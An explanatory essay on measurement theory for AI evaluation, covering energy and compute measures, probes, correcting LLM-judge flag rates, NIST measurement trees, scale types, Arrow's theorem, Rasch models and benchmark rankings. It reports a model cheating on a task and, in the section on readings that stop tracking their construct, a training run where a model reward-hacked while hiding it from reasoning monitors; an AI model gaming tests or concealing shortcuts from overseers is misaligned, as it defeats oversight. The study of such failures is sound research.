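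But the chips account for only part of the energy a real system uses. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the ordinary processors and memory that support the chips use another 0.06 watt-hours per query, and spare servers waiting for busy periods use 0.04. The total is then 0.24. Cooling and power conversion might add a fifth, bringing it to about 0.29. If training the model took 50 gigawatt-hours and the model answers 500 billion queries before its developer retires it, each query's share of the training is another 0.1 watt-hours. "Energy per query" can therefore be anything from 0.14 to 0.39 watt-hours, depending on what is included, even if every meter is accurate. A comparison between two companies means little unless both include the same things. Even then, energy per query doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

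The *systems layer* contains the software that schedules and runs the work. Delay and throughput are typical observables here, and so is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. A developer can total it from job logs, which is close to direct measurement. Outsiders usually estimate it with a rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

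6 × (1 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. This model falls just below that threshold, and two trillion more training tokens would put it just above. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and also counts later fine-tuning. Legislators chose compute because a developer can know it before testing the model, but it is an indirect measure of capability. Better data or training methods can produce a more capable model from the same compute. The same trained model can also perform differently depending on how it is run, as o1 did on AIME, where it scored much higher when OpenAI let it produce more answers per problem. The EU law partly allows for this by letting a provider argue that its model does not pose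 the risks the threshold implies.

At the *model layer*, an evaluator with access can read the weights or the *activations*, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes a text. Reading them is direct measurement, but nobody can tell what several thousand numbers mean by looking at them. Researchers therefore train *probes*, small classifiers that predict a label from activations. For example, they might record a model's activations h on 500 true statements and 500 false ones, then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The score on a new statement is an indirect measurement of whether the model represents that statement as true.

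A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. If the false statements in its training set happened to be longer than the true ones, it may have learned to detect length. Even a probe that detects the right thing does not show that the model uses the information. A researcher can test this by changing the activations along the direction w and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, a newsletter piece by akulakov, describes emotion probes used during training and reports that internal representations of "desperation" rose before the model began to cheat on a task and fell after it succeeded. This is secondhand evidence of a correlation. The piece also suggests that the pattern looks like emotional coping, an interpretation that would need much more support than a classifier's score.

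The *behaviour layer* consists of the system's outputs, such as answers, classifications and actions. An evaluator can directly count the replies that a judge flags as harmful, but has to infer the rate of harm from that count.

The *contextual layer* covers what happens among people or among several AI systems. Perrier mentions cooperation and alignment with human values, but says that definitions in this layer are still unsettled. A user's rating of a chatbot is easier to observe. In a pilot study, NIST (2025) asked testers to rate the information they received on seven-point scales, one of which ran from "inaccurate" to "accurate". The ratings directly record what testers thought, but they are a weak, indirect measure of accuracy, because people who ask a chatbot for travel information often don't already know the answer.

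### From a judge's flags to a rate of harm

Suppose a company wants to know how often its customer-service chatbot gives harmful replies. Its staff cannot read every reply, so they use a second language model as a judge, which flags 14% of replies. The staff also label a smaller *calibration set* by hand. On this set, the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (its *specificity*).

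Flags come from two sources. If θ is the true share of harmful replies, the judge correctly flags 0.90θ of all replies and wrongly flags 0.05(1 − θ). The total has to equal the observed 14%:

0.14 = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ) = 0.05 + 0.85θ

θ = (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 0.106

So about 10.6% of replies are harmful. In every 1,000 replies there are about 106 harmful ones, of which the judge flags 95, and 894 harmless ones, of which it flags 45. Nearly a third of the flags are false alarms. The general formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way, is:

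θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, along with a confidence interval that allows for errors in the calibration set.

The correction can be large or small. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on skills for AI agents, a classifier flagged 26.1% of skills as vulnerable. With a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the judge in the chatbot example had flagged only 4% of replies, the corrected rate would be about −1%, because a judge with that specificity should flag at least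 5% of replies even if none are harmful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar limit of 3.2% for its own classifier and sets the estimate to zero when the flagged rate is below that.

The denominator largely determines how reliable the corrected rate is. With a denominator of 0.85, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points. With a sensitivity of only 20% and the same specificity, the denominator would be 0.15 and the same error would move the corrected rate by almost 7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge this weak, which caught roughly a fifth of known defect patterns in a system of agents that handle transactions. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations.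 The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, such a zero puts no limit on the true rate, because nobody knows whether the judge can detect the defects that are present.

Even a good judge's calibration may not carry over to another system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a calibration across models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on each. Suppose the company replaces its chatbot with one whose harmful replies are subtler, so that the judge catches only 60% of them. If the judge still flags 14% of all replies, the true rate of harmful replies is 0.09/0.55, or about 16%, but the old calibration would still give 10.6%.

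The paper also describes a method that starts from human labels on the system under test. It takes the share of calibration replies that people found harmful and adds a weighted correction, which is the judge's flagged rate in the large sample minus its flagged rate in the calibration set. The weight is chosen to reduce variance. If people found 11% of the calibration replies harmful, and the judge flagged 15% of those replies and 14% of the large sample, a weight of 1 gives 11% + (14% − 15%) = 10%. This method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately, but the company would need fresh labels for each new chatbot.

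Concluding from the 10.6% rate that the chatbot is "safe for customers", or "unsafe", requires several more assumptions. The people who labelled the calibration set must have used a definition of harm that suits these customers, and the sampled replies must resemble the ones customers will receive. The rate counts a rude remark and dangerous medical advice equally, so someone also has to account for severity. A customer's chance of seeing a harmful reply also depends on how many replies they receive. If harmful replies occurred independently, a customer who received ten replies would have about a 67% chance of seeing at least one. Whether that customer is harmed depends on whether they believe the reply and act on it, and on whether a member of staff can step in. The chatbot must also stay the same after the test. Finally, measurement can't determine what rate of which harms is acceptable,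 so the company has to make that value judgement.

### When a reading stops tracking its construct

Sensitivity can also change during training, sometimes because of the training itself. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

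Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone relying on the terms alone would have thought that hacking had declined sharply.

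This would mislead an evaluator who measured the check's sensitivity at the start and still used that figure at the end. Suppose a batch of tasks had 100 hacks at the start, and hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them. The reasoning would then have revealed about 89 of 100 hacks at the start and 80 of 126 at the end. Dividing 80 by the starting sensitivity of 88.8% would give an estimate of about 90 hacks, a fall of 10% when the true number had risen by 26%.

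The case is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. But it is one small run, not part of any production model, and detecting silent hacks relies on indirect signs in the solutions. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Evaluators can draw the wider lesson that they should repeat calibration after any training that rewards or punishes what they observe.

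### NIST's measurement trees

The judge example leads from one observable to one rate, but most evaluations have to combine many observables. A pilot study in NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) shows one way to do this openly. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that the pilot tested seven applications from five organizations on three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel. Each task had three kinds of test. In *model testing*, an engineer ran scripted prompts. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in *field testing*, people used it as they normally might.

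Annotators then labelled the dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the results in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is a *measurement tree*. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines such a tree as a nested grouping of the data, plus a function for each group that summarizes the groups directly below it. The paper uses the data points 1, 3, 2 and 2 as an example. If the tree groups them as (1, 3) and (2, 2) and every function is the mean, both groups score 2 and so does the top of the tree. If every function is the maximum, the groups score 3 and 2 and the top scores 3. Regrouping the data as (1) and (3, 2, 2) with means gives about 1.67 at the top. The same data produce three different results, and the tree shows which grouping and functions led to each.

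A CoRIx tree has five levels. The bottom level contains individual labels and questionnaire answers, each converted to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means riskier. The second level summarizes all the answers to each question, such as whether the information was out of date. The third has one score for the annotators' labels and another for the users' perceptions. The fourth combines these two into a score for each kind of test, and the fifth is an overall score for the risk that the application is not valid and reliable. Each score above the bottom level is the mean of the scores below it, or the median for some of the field-testing data, except the overall score, which is the maximum of the scores for the three kinds of test. The table shows NIST's published scores for three of the applications.

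| | Travel planner | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 came from model testing, which used only eight scripted prompts for this task. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for them "the more raw, the better". Annotators' answers to five questions gave scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, with a mean of 6.30. Because the scripted prompts involved no users, there were no user perceptions to average in, and this mean became the model-testing score. It also became the overall score, which is the maximum of the three testing scores. Using the median instead would give an overall score of 3.39.

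Using the maximum as a risk score is defensible because an average could hide a serious problem found in only one kind of test. But the smallest and least realistic sample can then determine the result. Field testers rated the same meal planner at only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may handle scripted prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not represent real use. If users missed problems, the high score is the more trustworthy one, but if the prompts don't represent real use, it is nearly irrelevant. The tree shows where the scores disagree, but not which explanation is correct.

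NIST counts a *guardrail violation* both when an application reveals something it should withhold and when it withholds something it should reveal, so a careless application and an overcautious one can get the same score. Annotators found violations hard to judge. In one set of 964 answers, which NIST labels "non-calibrated", they recorded 185 violations and 445 cases with none, and gave no yes-or-no answer for the other 334. A "calibrated" set had 49 violations and 218 cases with none. Among the definite answers, the violation rate was 29% in the first set and 18% in the second, though the two sets may cover different dialogues.

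The tasks in NIST's pilot are also stand-ins for more serious risks. Red teamers tried to extract TV spoilers because NIST wanted a harmless substitute for private or dangerous information. The pilot's scores do not show whether an application that reveals spoilers would also reveal someone's medical records, which would need to be tested separately.

Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no uncertainty estimates, so they do not rank the models, which also did different tasks. The index has not been formally validated, and NIST matched questions to the construct only after testing. NIST plans to do this matching during design in future and to explore weighting the indicators. In September 2026, it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

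Even without uncertainty, some applications could not be ranked against each other. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and suitable functions have a partial order, in which one tree ranks at or below another only if each of its nodes ranks at or below the matching node in the other. Even if the TV application and the meal planner had done the same task, their scores would not allow a ranking, because one did better in model testing and the other in field testing, a difference that the single number at the top of each tree does not show.

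### Combining measurements across layers

Perrier says that measures from different layers will "compose" into an end-to-end framework, and that a general theory should offer principles for how they might combine, but he doesn't state any. The examples above suggest that the difficulty varies a lot from one pair of layers to another. Energy per query combines power, from the physical layer, with running time, from the systems layer, using a rule from physics. The estimate of training compute combines parameters and tokens, using a rule that follows roughly from a network's arithmetic. For a judge's flags, the rule comes from probability theory, provided that the calibration holds. NIST's trees use a rule that their designers chose, and the trees cover only behaviour and people's reactions to it.

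No comparable rule connects training compute to capability. Researchers can fit a curve to past models, but they have to fit it again when training methods change. The formal definition of an observable does not help, because in measure theory any ordinary arithmetical combination of observables is also an observable. For example, three times a chatbot's energy use plus its average satisfaction rating counts as an observable. The theory would need a further condition to pick out the meaningful combinations.

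The layers also overlap, and Perrier describes his own list as "by no means complete or mutually exclusive". Written reasoning, for example, is an output and so belongs to the behaviour layer, but developers also read it as evidence of what happens inside the model. In the run that Google described, training optimised the reasoning like any other output, and it became worse evidence of what happens inside the model.

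The stack is still useful for planning an evaluation because it shows what evidence each claim needs. A claim about energy needs a meter and a stated boundary, a claim about internal representations needs access to activations, and a claim about customers needs data about customers. The stack can also expose a gap in an argument, such as when a claim about the contextual layer rests entirely on behaviour in scripted tests. The evaluator then has to find evidence that connects the test behaviour to the claim.

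## Do the numbers give a ranking, equal steps or true proportions?

An observable gives each system a number, but we still need to know which arithmetic on those numbers is meaningful. If system A answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and system B answers 40, A has given twice as many right answers. This does not show that A is twice as capable, or even that the difference in their capability has a definite size. The representational theory of measurement gives the most exact account of when such claims make sense.

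### From a relation to a scale

In this theory, numbers have to mirror relations among the systems. If a ⪰ b means that system a is at least as capable as system b, a scale f has to satisfy:

a ⪰ b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b)

The more capable system gets the higher number. (Perrier's abstract prints the inequality the wrong way round in two places, which would give it the lower one.)

Such a scale needs a relation that is transitive and *complete*, meaning that any two systems can be compared. For a finite set of systems, these two conditions also guarantee an ordinal scale, one that represents order alone. To prove this, let f(a) be the number of systems in the set that a is at least as capable as. If a ⪰ b, then by transitivity a's count includes every system in b's count, so f(a) ≥ f(b). If a ⪰ b is false, then b ⪰ a by completeness, and b's count includes every system in a's count plus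 b itself, which a's count excludes, so f(b) > f(a).

This is a simple *representation theorem*, a proof that a scale exists. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a study of the scores used for search engines, explains that a full account also needs a *uniqueness theorem*, which establishes which other functions would work equally well. Here, any function that keeps the order works. Three systems could get 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 10 and 11, so the size of the gaps carries no information.

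An interval scale requires evaluators to order the *steps* between systems as well as the systems themselves, for example by establishing that a's lead over b is at least as large as c's lead over d. These comparisons must be consistent with each other, and f must preserve them, so that f(a) − f(b) ≥ f(c) − f(d) exactly when a's lead is at least as large. A ratio scale also needs a true zero, which usually comes from an operation that combines things, such as laying rods end to end. Energy use can be combined this way, since two jobs together use the sum of what each uses. No one has found such an operation for reasoning. Running two copies of a model doubles the energy use but doesn't produce a system with twice the reasoning ability.

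In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by their *permissible transformations*, the changes to the numbers that preserve everything the scale represents. The AI examples in the table are Perrier's. One involves item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models of test answers that includes the Rasch model.

| Scale type | Permissible transformations | AI example | A claim it supports |
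|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of architecture | A and B are both transformers |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Place on a leaderboard | A ranks above B |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Ability score from an IRT model | A leads B by as much as C leads D |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Training time, energy, number of parameters | Training A took twice as long as training B |

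The IRT score has no true zero because adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty does not change the model's predictions, as *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) points out.

A claim is *meaningful* on a scale if no permissible transformation can change whether it is true. The same percentage can therefore support different claims depending on what it stands for. As a count of right answers, it has a true zero and forms a ratio scale. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) argues that as a measure of ability it supports only an ordinal reading, and compares ordinal scores with the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by what scratches what. If a benchmark has many questions of middling difficulty, a small gain in ability around that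 level raises the score a lot, while the same gain elsewhere hardly raises it.

### Two averages that disagree

Most leaderboards average scores over several tasks, and an average depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose two systems each attempt two tasks. The last column uses the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), which the Rasch model predicts.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean accuracy | Mean log-odds |
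|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| System B | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 0.78 |

A leads on mean accuracy and B leads on mean log-odds. The log-odds transformation is strictly increasing, so it keeps the order within each task, but it stretches the ends of the scale. A score of 95% becomes 2.94, 60% becomes 0.41 and 20% becomes −1.39, so B's excellent result on task 1 outweighs its poor one on task 2. If accuracy is only an ordinal measure of ability, "A has the higher average ability" is not a meaningful claim.

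Mean accuracy is easy to justify when it is used to predict completed work rather than to measure ability. A company with 100 jobs of each type can expect A to complete 120 and B to complete 115, so it should choose A if each completed job is worth the same. B becomes the better choice if task 1 makes up more than about 53% of the jobs. If each job requires success at both tasks, and the two successes are independent, A completes 36% of jobs and B completes 19%.

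The argument for log-odds depends on the Rasch model, in which a single ability explains success on both tasks and the difference between two systems' log-odds is the same on every task. Here B leads by 2.54 on task 1 and trails by 1.79 on task 2. Unless these gaps are due to chance, the model is wrong for these systems, and the mean log-odds does not measure a shared ability either. An evaluator interested in ability would do better to report the two results separately.

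Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that people may be able to rank models by criteria such as interpretability, but a ranking does not show how far apart the models are, and a mean depends on those distances.

### Majorities that go in a circle

One way to avoid averages is to count wins. System A beats system B if it does better on most tasks, which requires only an order within each task. Unfortunately, this can fail with just three systems and three tasks:

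| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| System B | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| System C | 50% | 70% | 90% |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. The relation is complete but not transitive, so a scale would need f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which no numbers satisfy. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785.

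Gordienko and colleagues found a real cycle in HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They counted one model as better than another if it won on at least two of three metrics, which were accuracy, response time and response length, with shorter times and responses counting as better. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. When they searched across different sets of three metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they were looking for cycles, this shows that cycles are easy to find, but it is weaker evidence of how often an evaluator who had already chosen three metrics would find one.

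Averaging each model's *ranks* avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. For the subject of world history, Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a ranking of 15 models. Llama-2 was less accurate than all of them, but its speed was between that of GPT-3.5 and the slower Claude-3-Opus. Claude-3-Opus therefore fell one place in the ranking by speed while GPT-3.5 kept its place, which moved Claude-3-Opus from third overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 subjects.

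The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings avoids all such trouble. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule can produce a complete and transitive ranking from every possible combination of rankings while also meeting these conditions:

- If every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single metric always decides the outcome.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the metrics order A and B.

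The theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because averages use more than rankings. But averaging needs a common unit, so someone has to decide, for example, how many percentage points of accuracy a second of waiting is worth.

The other way to avoid the problem relies on the fact that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues test for *single-peaked* rankings, where the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority comparison then gives a consistent ranking. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 41%. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports no cycles among four models on 253 items, and three methods of aggregation gave the same ranking on the metrics it considered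 sound. But four models is a small test, and the paper notes that cycles are more likely with more models and more varied tasks.

### Comparing without a single ranking

An evaluator can also allow some systems to be incomparable. Suppose a ⪰ b means that a does at least as well as b on *every* task. This relation is always transitive but often incomplete, so it is a partial order, like the one among NIST's measurement trees. A single number per system can't represent it, because any two numbers are comparable. A profile of several numbers can, if a ranks at or above b only when each of a's numbers is at least as high as b's. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) argues that the representational theory has neglected such cases and proposes extending it with non-numerical scales. The drawback is that fewer pairs of systems remain comparable as tasks are added. With a hundred tasks, one lucky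 win is enough to make a weak system incomparable with a strong one.

Stochastic dominance, which Perrier suggests for systems whose results vary, settles rather more. System a dominates system b if, for every quality level, a is at least as likely as b to reach it. Suppose that experts grade 100 reports from each of three systems:

| | Poor | Adequate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
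| System B | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| System C | 5 | 70 | 25 |

A dominates B, since 90 of its reports are at least adequate against B's 80, and 50 are good against 40. A will therefore have the higher mean under any scoring that gives better grades higher numbers. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C produces more reports that are at least adequate but fewer good ones. If poor, adequate and good reports score 0, 1 and 2, A has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2. If they score 0, 9 and 10, C has the higher mean, 8.8 to 8.6. Choosing between A and C requires a judgement about how bad a poor report is. Dominance also ignores which reports got which grade, so A might still be worse than B on one important kind of report.

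### Can order alone produce equal steps?

It might seem that no amount of ordering could ever reveal distances. In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that it can, if two things jointly affect a third. Their theory of *additive conjoint measurement* applies to ability and ease of task, which jointly affect the chance of success. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, gives the general form:

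P = f(A + B)

Here P is the chance of success, A is ability, B is the ease of the task and f is any increasing function. The theory requires only that the values of P can be ordered. If their order follows certain patterns, both ability and ease have interval scales.

*Single cancellation* requires that if one system does better than another on some task, it does at least as well on all the others. The systems with 60% and 60% and with 95% and 20% already fail this condition. *Double cancellation* is less obvious. Consider three systems and three tasks:

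| | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Middling system | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Strong system | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Scores rise along every row and down every column, so single cancellation holds. The weak system does better on the medium task (40%) than the middling system does on the hard one (30%). If success depended on the sum of a number for the system and a number for the task, moving from the hard task to the medium one would therefore have to add more than moving from the weak system to the middling one. The middling system also does better on the easy task (80%) than the strong system does on the medium one (70%), so moving from medium to easy would have to add more than moving from middling to strong. Together, these imply that moving from hard to easy adds more than moving from weak to strong, so the weak system should do better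 on the easy task than the strong system does on the hard one. But the weak system scores 50% and the strong system scores 60%, so no choice of numbers for the systems and tasks, and no choice of f, can make success here depend on a sum.

The full theory has other conditions, which finite data can't easily test, so passing both cancellation checks does not prove that an interval scale exists, though failing them is good evidence against one.

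### The dispute over the Rasch model

The Rasch model sets the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty, which looks exactly like the additive form that Luce and Tukey require. In 1979, Richard Perline and colleagues argued on this basis that the model is a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement. *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice* takes the same view and treats data that fit the model as measuring people and items on a common interval scale.

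Heene sets out two objections. The psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon pointed out that a Rasch model and a more flexible IRT model can both fit the same answers, and their estimates then agree only on the order of the test takers. The psychologist Joel Michell described what he called the Rasch paradox. Without random error, each person would get every item below a certain difficulty right and every harder one wrong. Such data give only an order, so the interval scale seems to depend on error, even though removing error should improve a measurement. Klaas Sijtsma replied that the error-free model discards information about distances within each step. Heene answers that this assumes such distances exist.

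The disagreement persists. *All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others*, a review of the health and psychology literature, found three incompatible positions: that only Rasch models yield interval measures, that other IRT models do too, and that no IRT model does.

An AI evaluator can come close to running Michell's thought experiment. Most language models have a setting that makes them always choose the most likely token, so they nearly always give the same answer to the same question. A table of such answers gives little more than an order. With the randomness left on, the evaluator can run a system on the same task a hundred times and estimate the probability in each cell of the table. A psychologist can't do this with a pupil, because the pupil would remember the question. For AI systems, the probabilities are therefore facts about the system's behavior, which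 weakens the complaint that the scale rests on mere error.

Even when the Rasch model fits perfectly, the choice of scale is partly a convention. If each ability and difficulty is replaced by its exponential, the model becomes odds = ability ÷ difficulty and predicts exactly the same answers. Adding one unit on the old scale is the same as multiplying by about 2.7 on the new one. "Equal steps" in ability therefore means equal changes in the log-odds of success, which is useful for prediction but means less than many people would assume.

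Researchers seldom check their data to see whether a given test supports even this much. Student and Read studied a method that draws thousands of three-by-three tables from the data and estimates how often they violate cancellation. Some violations occur by chance. In data they simulated from the Rasch model itself, the average violation rate ranged from about 3% to 20%, depending on the number of test takers and the items. They therefore recommend fitting the model, simulating 100 datasets from it and checking whether the real data have unusually many violations. The method could detect serious departures from the model with 1,000 test takers but not with 250. Benjamin Domingue, who developed the method, had earlier found more than twice the expected rate of violations in a reading test.

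Few AI benchmarks have results for 1,000 systems. The SWE-bench table in Truong and Koyejo's textbook has 134, although repeated runs would reduce the noise. Evaluators may also be tempted to delete the items that cause violations. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies Rasch measurement to language models used as raters, holds that the data should fit the Rasch model and not the other way round. Heene complains that researchers drop items until the fit looks good. Deleting a badly written item is reasonable. But if the deleted items are the ones where systems have different strengths, the remaining test measures a narrower construct than its name suggests.

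### Perrier's four-part declaration

Perrier proposes that anyone making a measurement claim should state four things: the empirical system (the objects and the relations among them), the numerical system, the mapping between them, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. He doesn't work through an example, but the table lists all four for the Hugging Face leaderboard under three readings of what its numbers mean. The leaderboard ranked open models by their average score on several benchmarks.

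| | Record of results | Ranking of capability | Scale of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical system | Submitted models and their shares of right answers | Submitted models and "at least as capable as" | Models and items, ordered jointly by chance of success |
| Numerical system | Numbers from 0 to 100, with order and ratios | Real numbers, with order | Real numbers, with order and differences |
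| Mapping | Mean score over the benchmarks | Mean score over the benchmarks | Ability estimate from an IRT model |
| Allowed transformations | ax, such as 78% to 0.78 | Any strictly increasing function | ax + b, with a > 0 |

The record of results is unproblematic, but most people visit a leaderboard for a ranking of capability. That ranking requires a complete and transitive relation between systems, and the order of the means has to match it. If scores on each benchmark are only ordinal, an allowed transformation of those scores can reverse the order of the means, as taking log-odds did for the two systems with two tasks. The leaderboard would then be ranking systems using score differences that have no meaning under its own declaration.

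Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, recommends something like the last column. He treats the averages as ordinal, because items differ in difficulty, and IRT estimates as interval. Given the dispute over the Rasch model, IRT estimates should be treated as interval only if they pass checks such as those of Student and Read.

A declaration of this kind would take evaluators very little effort, and it would expose some mistakes before anyone collects data. But it has no entry for uncertainty or evidence, so a developer could write "ax + b" in the last row without having tested anything.

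### Are rankings enough?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks much of this worry about scales is irrelevant, because benchmarks were never good at producing meaningful scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of models often does.

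His best evidence comes from image classification. When other researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, the benchmark that dominated the field in the 2010s, accuracies fell by 11% to 14% but the ranking of models hardly changed. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) used a dataset that differs much more from the original. It has as many classes and images as ImageNet, but the classes are arbitrary and the labels come from noisy web captions that nobody checked. They trained six architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt-L (2022), from scratch on this dataset. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the six ranked in the same order on both datasets.

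This is impressive, though the six architectures span a decade of rapid progress, and models that are closer together would be a harder test. The result also goes beyond order, since each architecture's improvement over AlexNet, as a ratio of accuracies, was roughly the same on both datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt's argument for preferring rankings goes beyond order too. They imagine two benchmarks that are identical except for their shares of random labels, so they measure the same thing but give different scores. If a fifth of the labels are random, accuracies of 85% and 75% fall to about 68% and 60%, which preserves both their order and their ratio.

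Rankings of language models have been less consistent across benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs on average. Even between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau was only 0.55.

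Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models had seen more material resembling the tests, so they fine-tuned every model on the same training data for each benchmark before testing it. Average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single factor then accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. These are strong results for models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they tested. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks with a method that needs no training data for the task. But the new ranking is of what Zhang and colleagues call potential, and someone who will use a model without the extra training needs to know how it performs as it is.

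Rankings also hold up better when the test resembles the use. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models forecast what will happen when a company changes something. In 89% of pairs among 12 models, the model it ranked higher was also better at forecasting real changes. For the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by which answers people prefer, the figure was only 60%, not much better than chance. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) found that rewriting the test texts alone reshuffled the ranking of models that convert text into numbers for search, with an average tau of 0.555 in English. Hardt accepts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era don't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding weak models can reorder the leaders.

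Sometimes the data can support only a ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, uses a Bradley–Terry model, which infers each system's strength from its wins and losses against others. When one system wins almost every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit, so the benchmark reports only ranks in such cases. According to *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025), small subsets of a benchmark reproduce the full benchmark's order more often when the models' scores are further apart. A ranking omits those gaps, so readers generally can't tell from it alone which places a new sample would reverse.

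A ranking is enough to choose the best of several equally priced systems for one job, or to decide which of two training methods to develop further. Deciding whether the better system is worth twice the price also requires knowing how much better it is.

Checking whether a system meets a safety threshold requires an order that includes the threshold, but not equal steps. Ranking systems only against each other isn't enough, because even the best may be unsafe. A geologist can tell that a stone is harder than quartz if it scratches quartz. An evaluator could use a set of reference tasks in the same way, if success on them reliably separated acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

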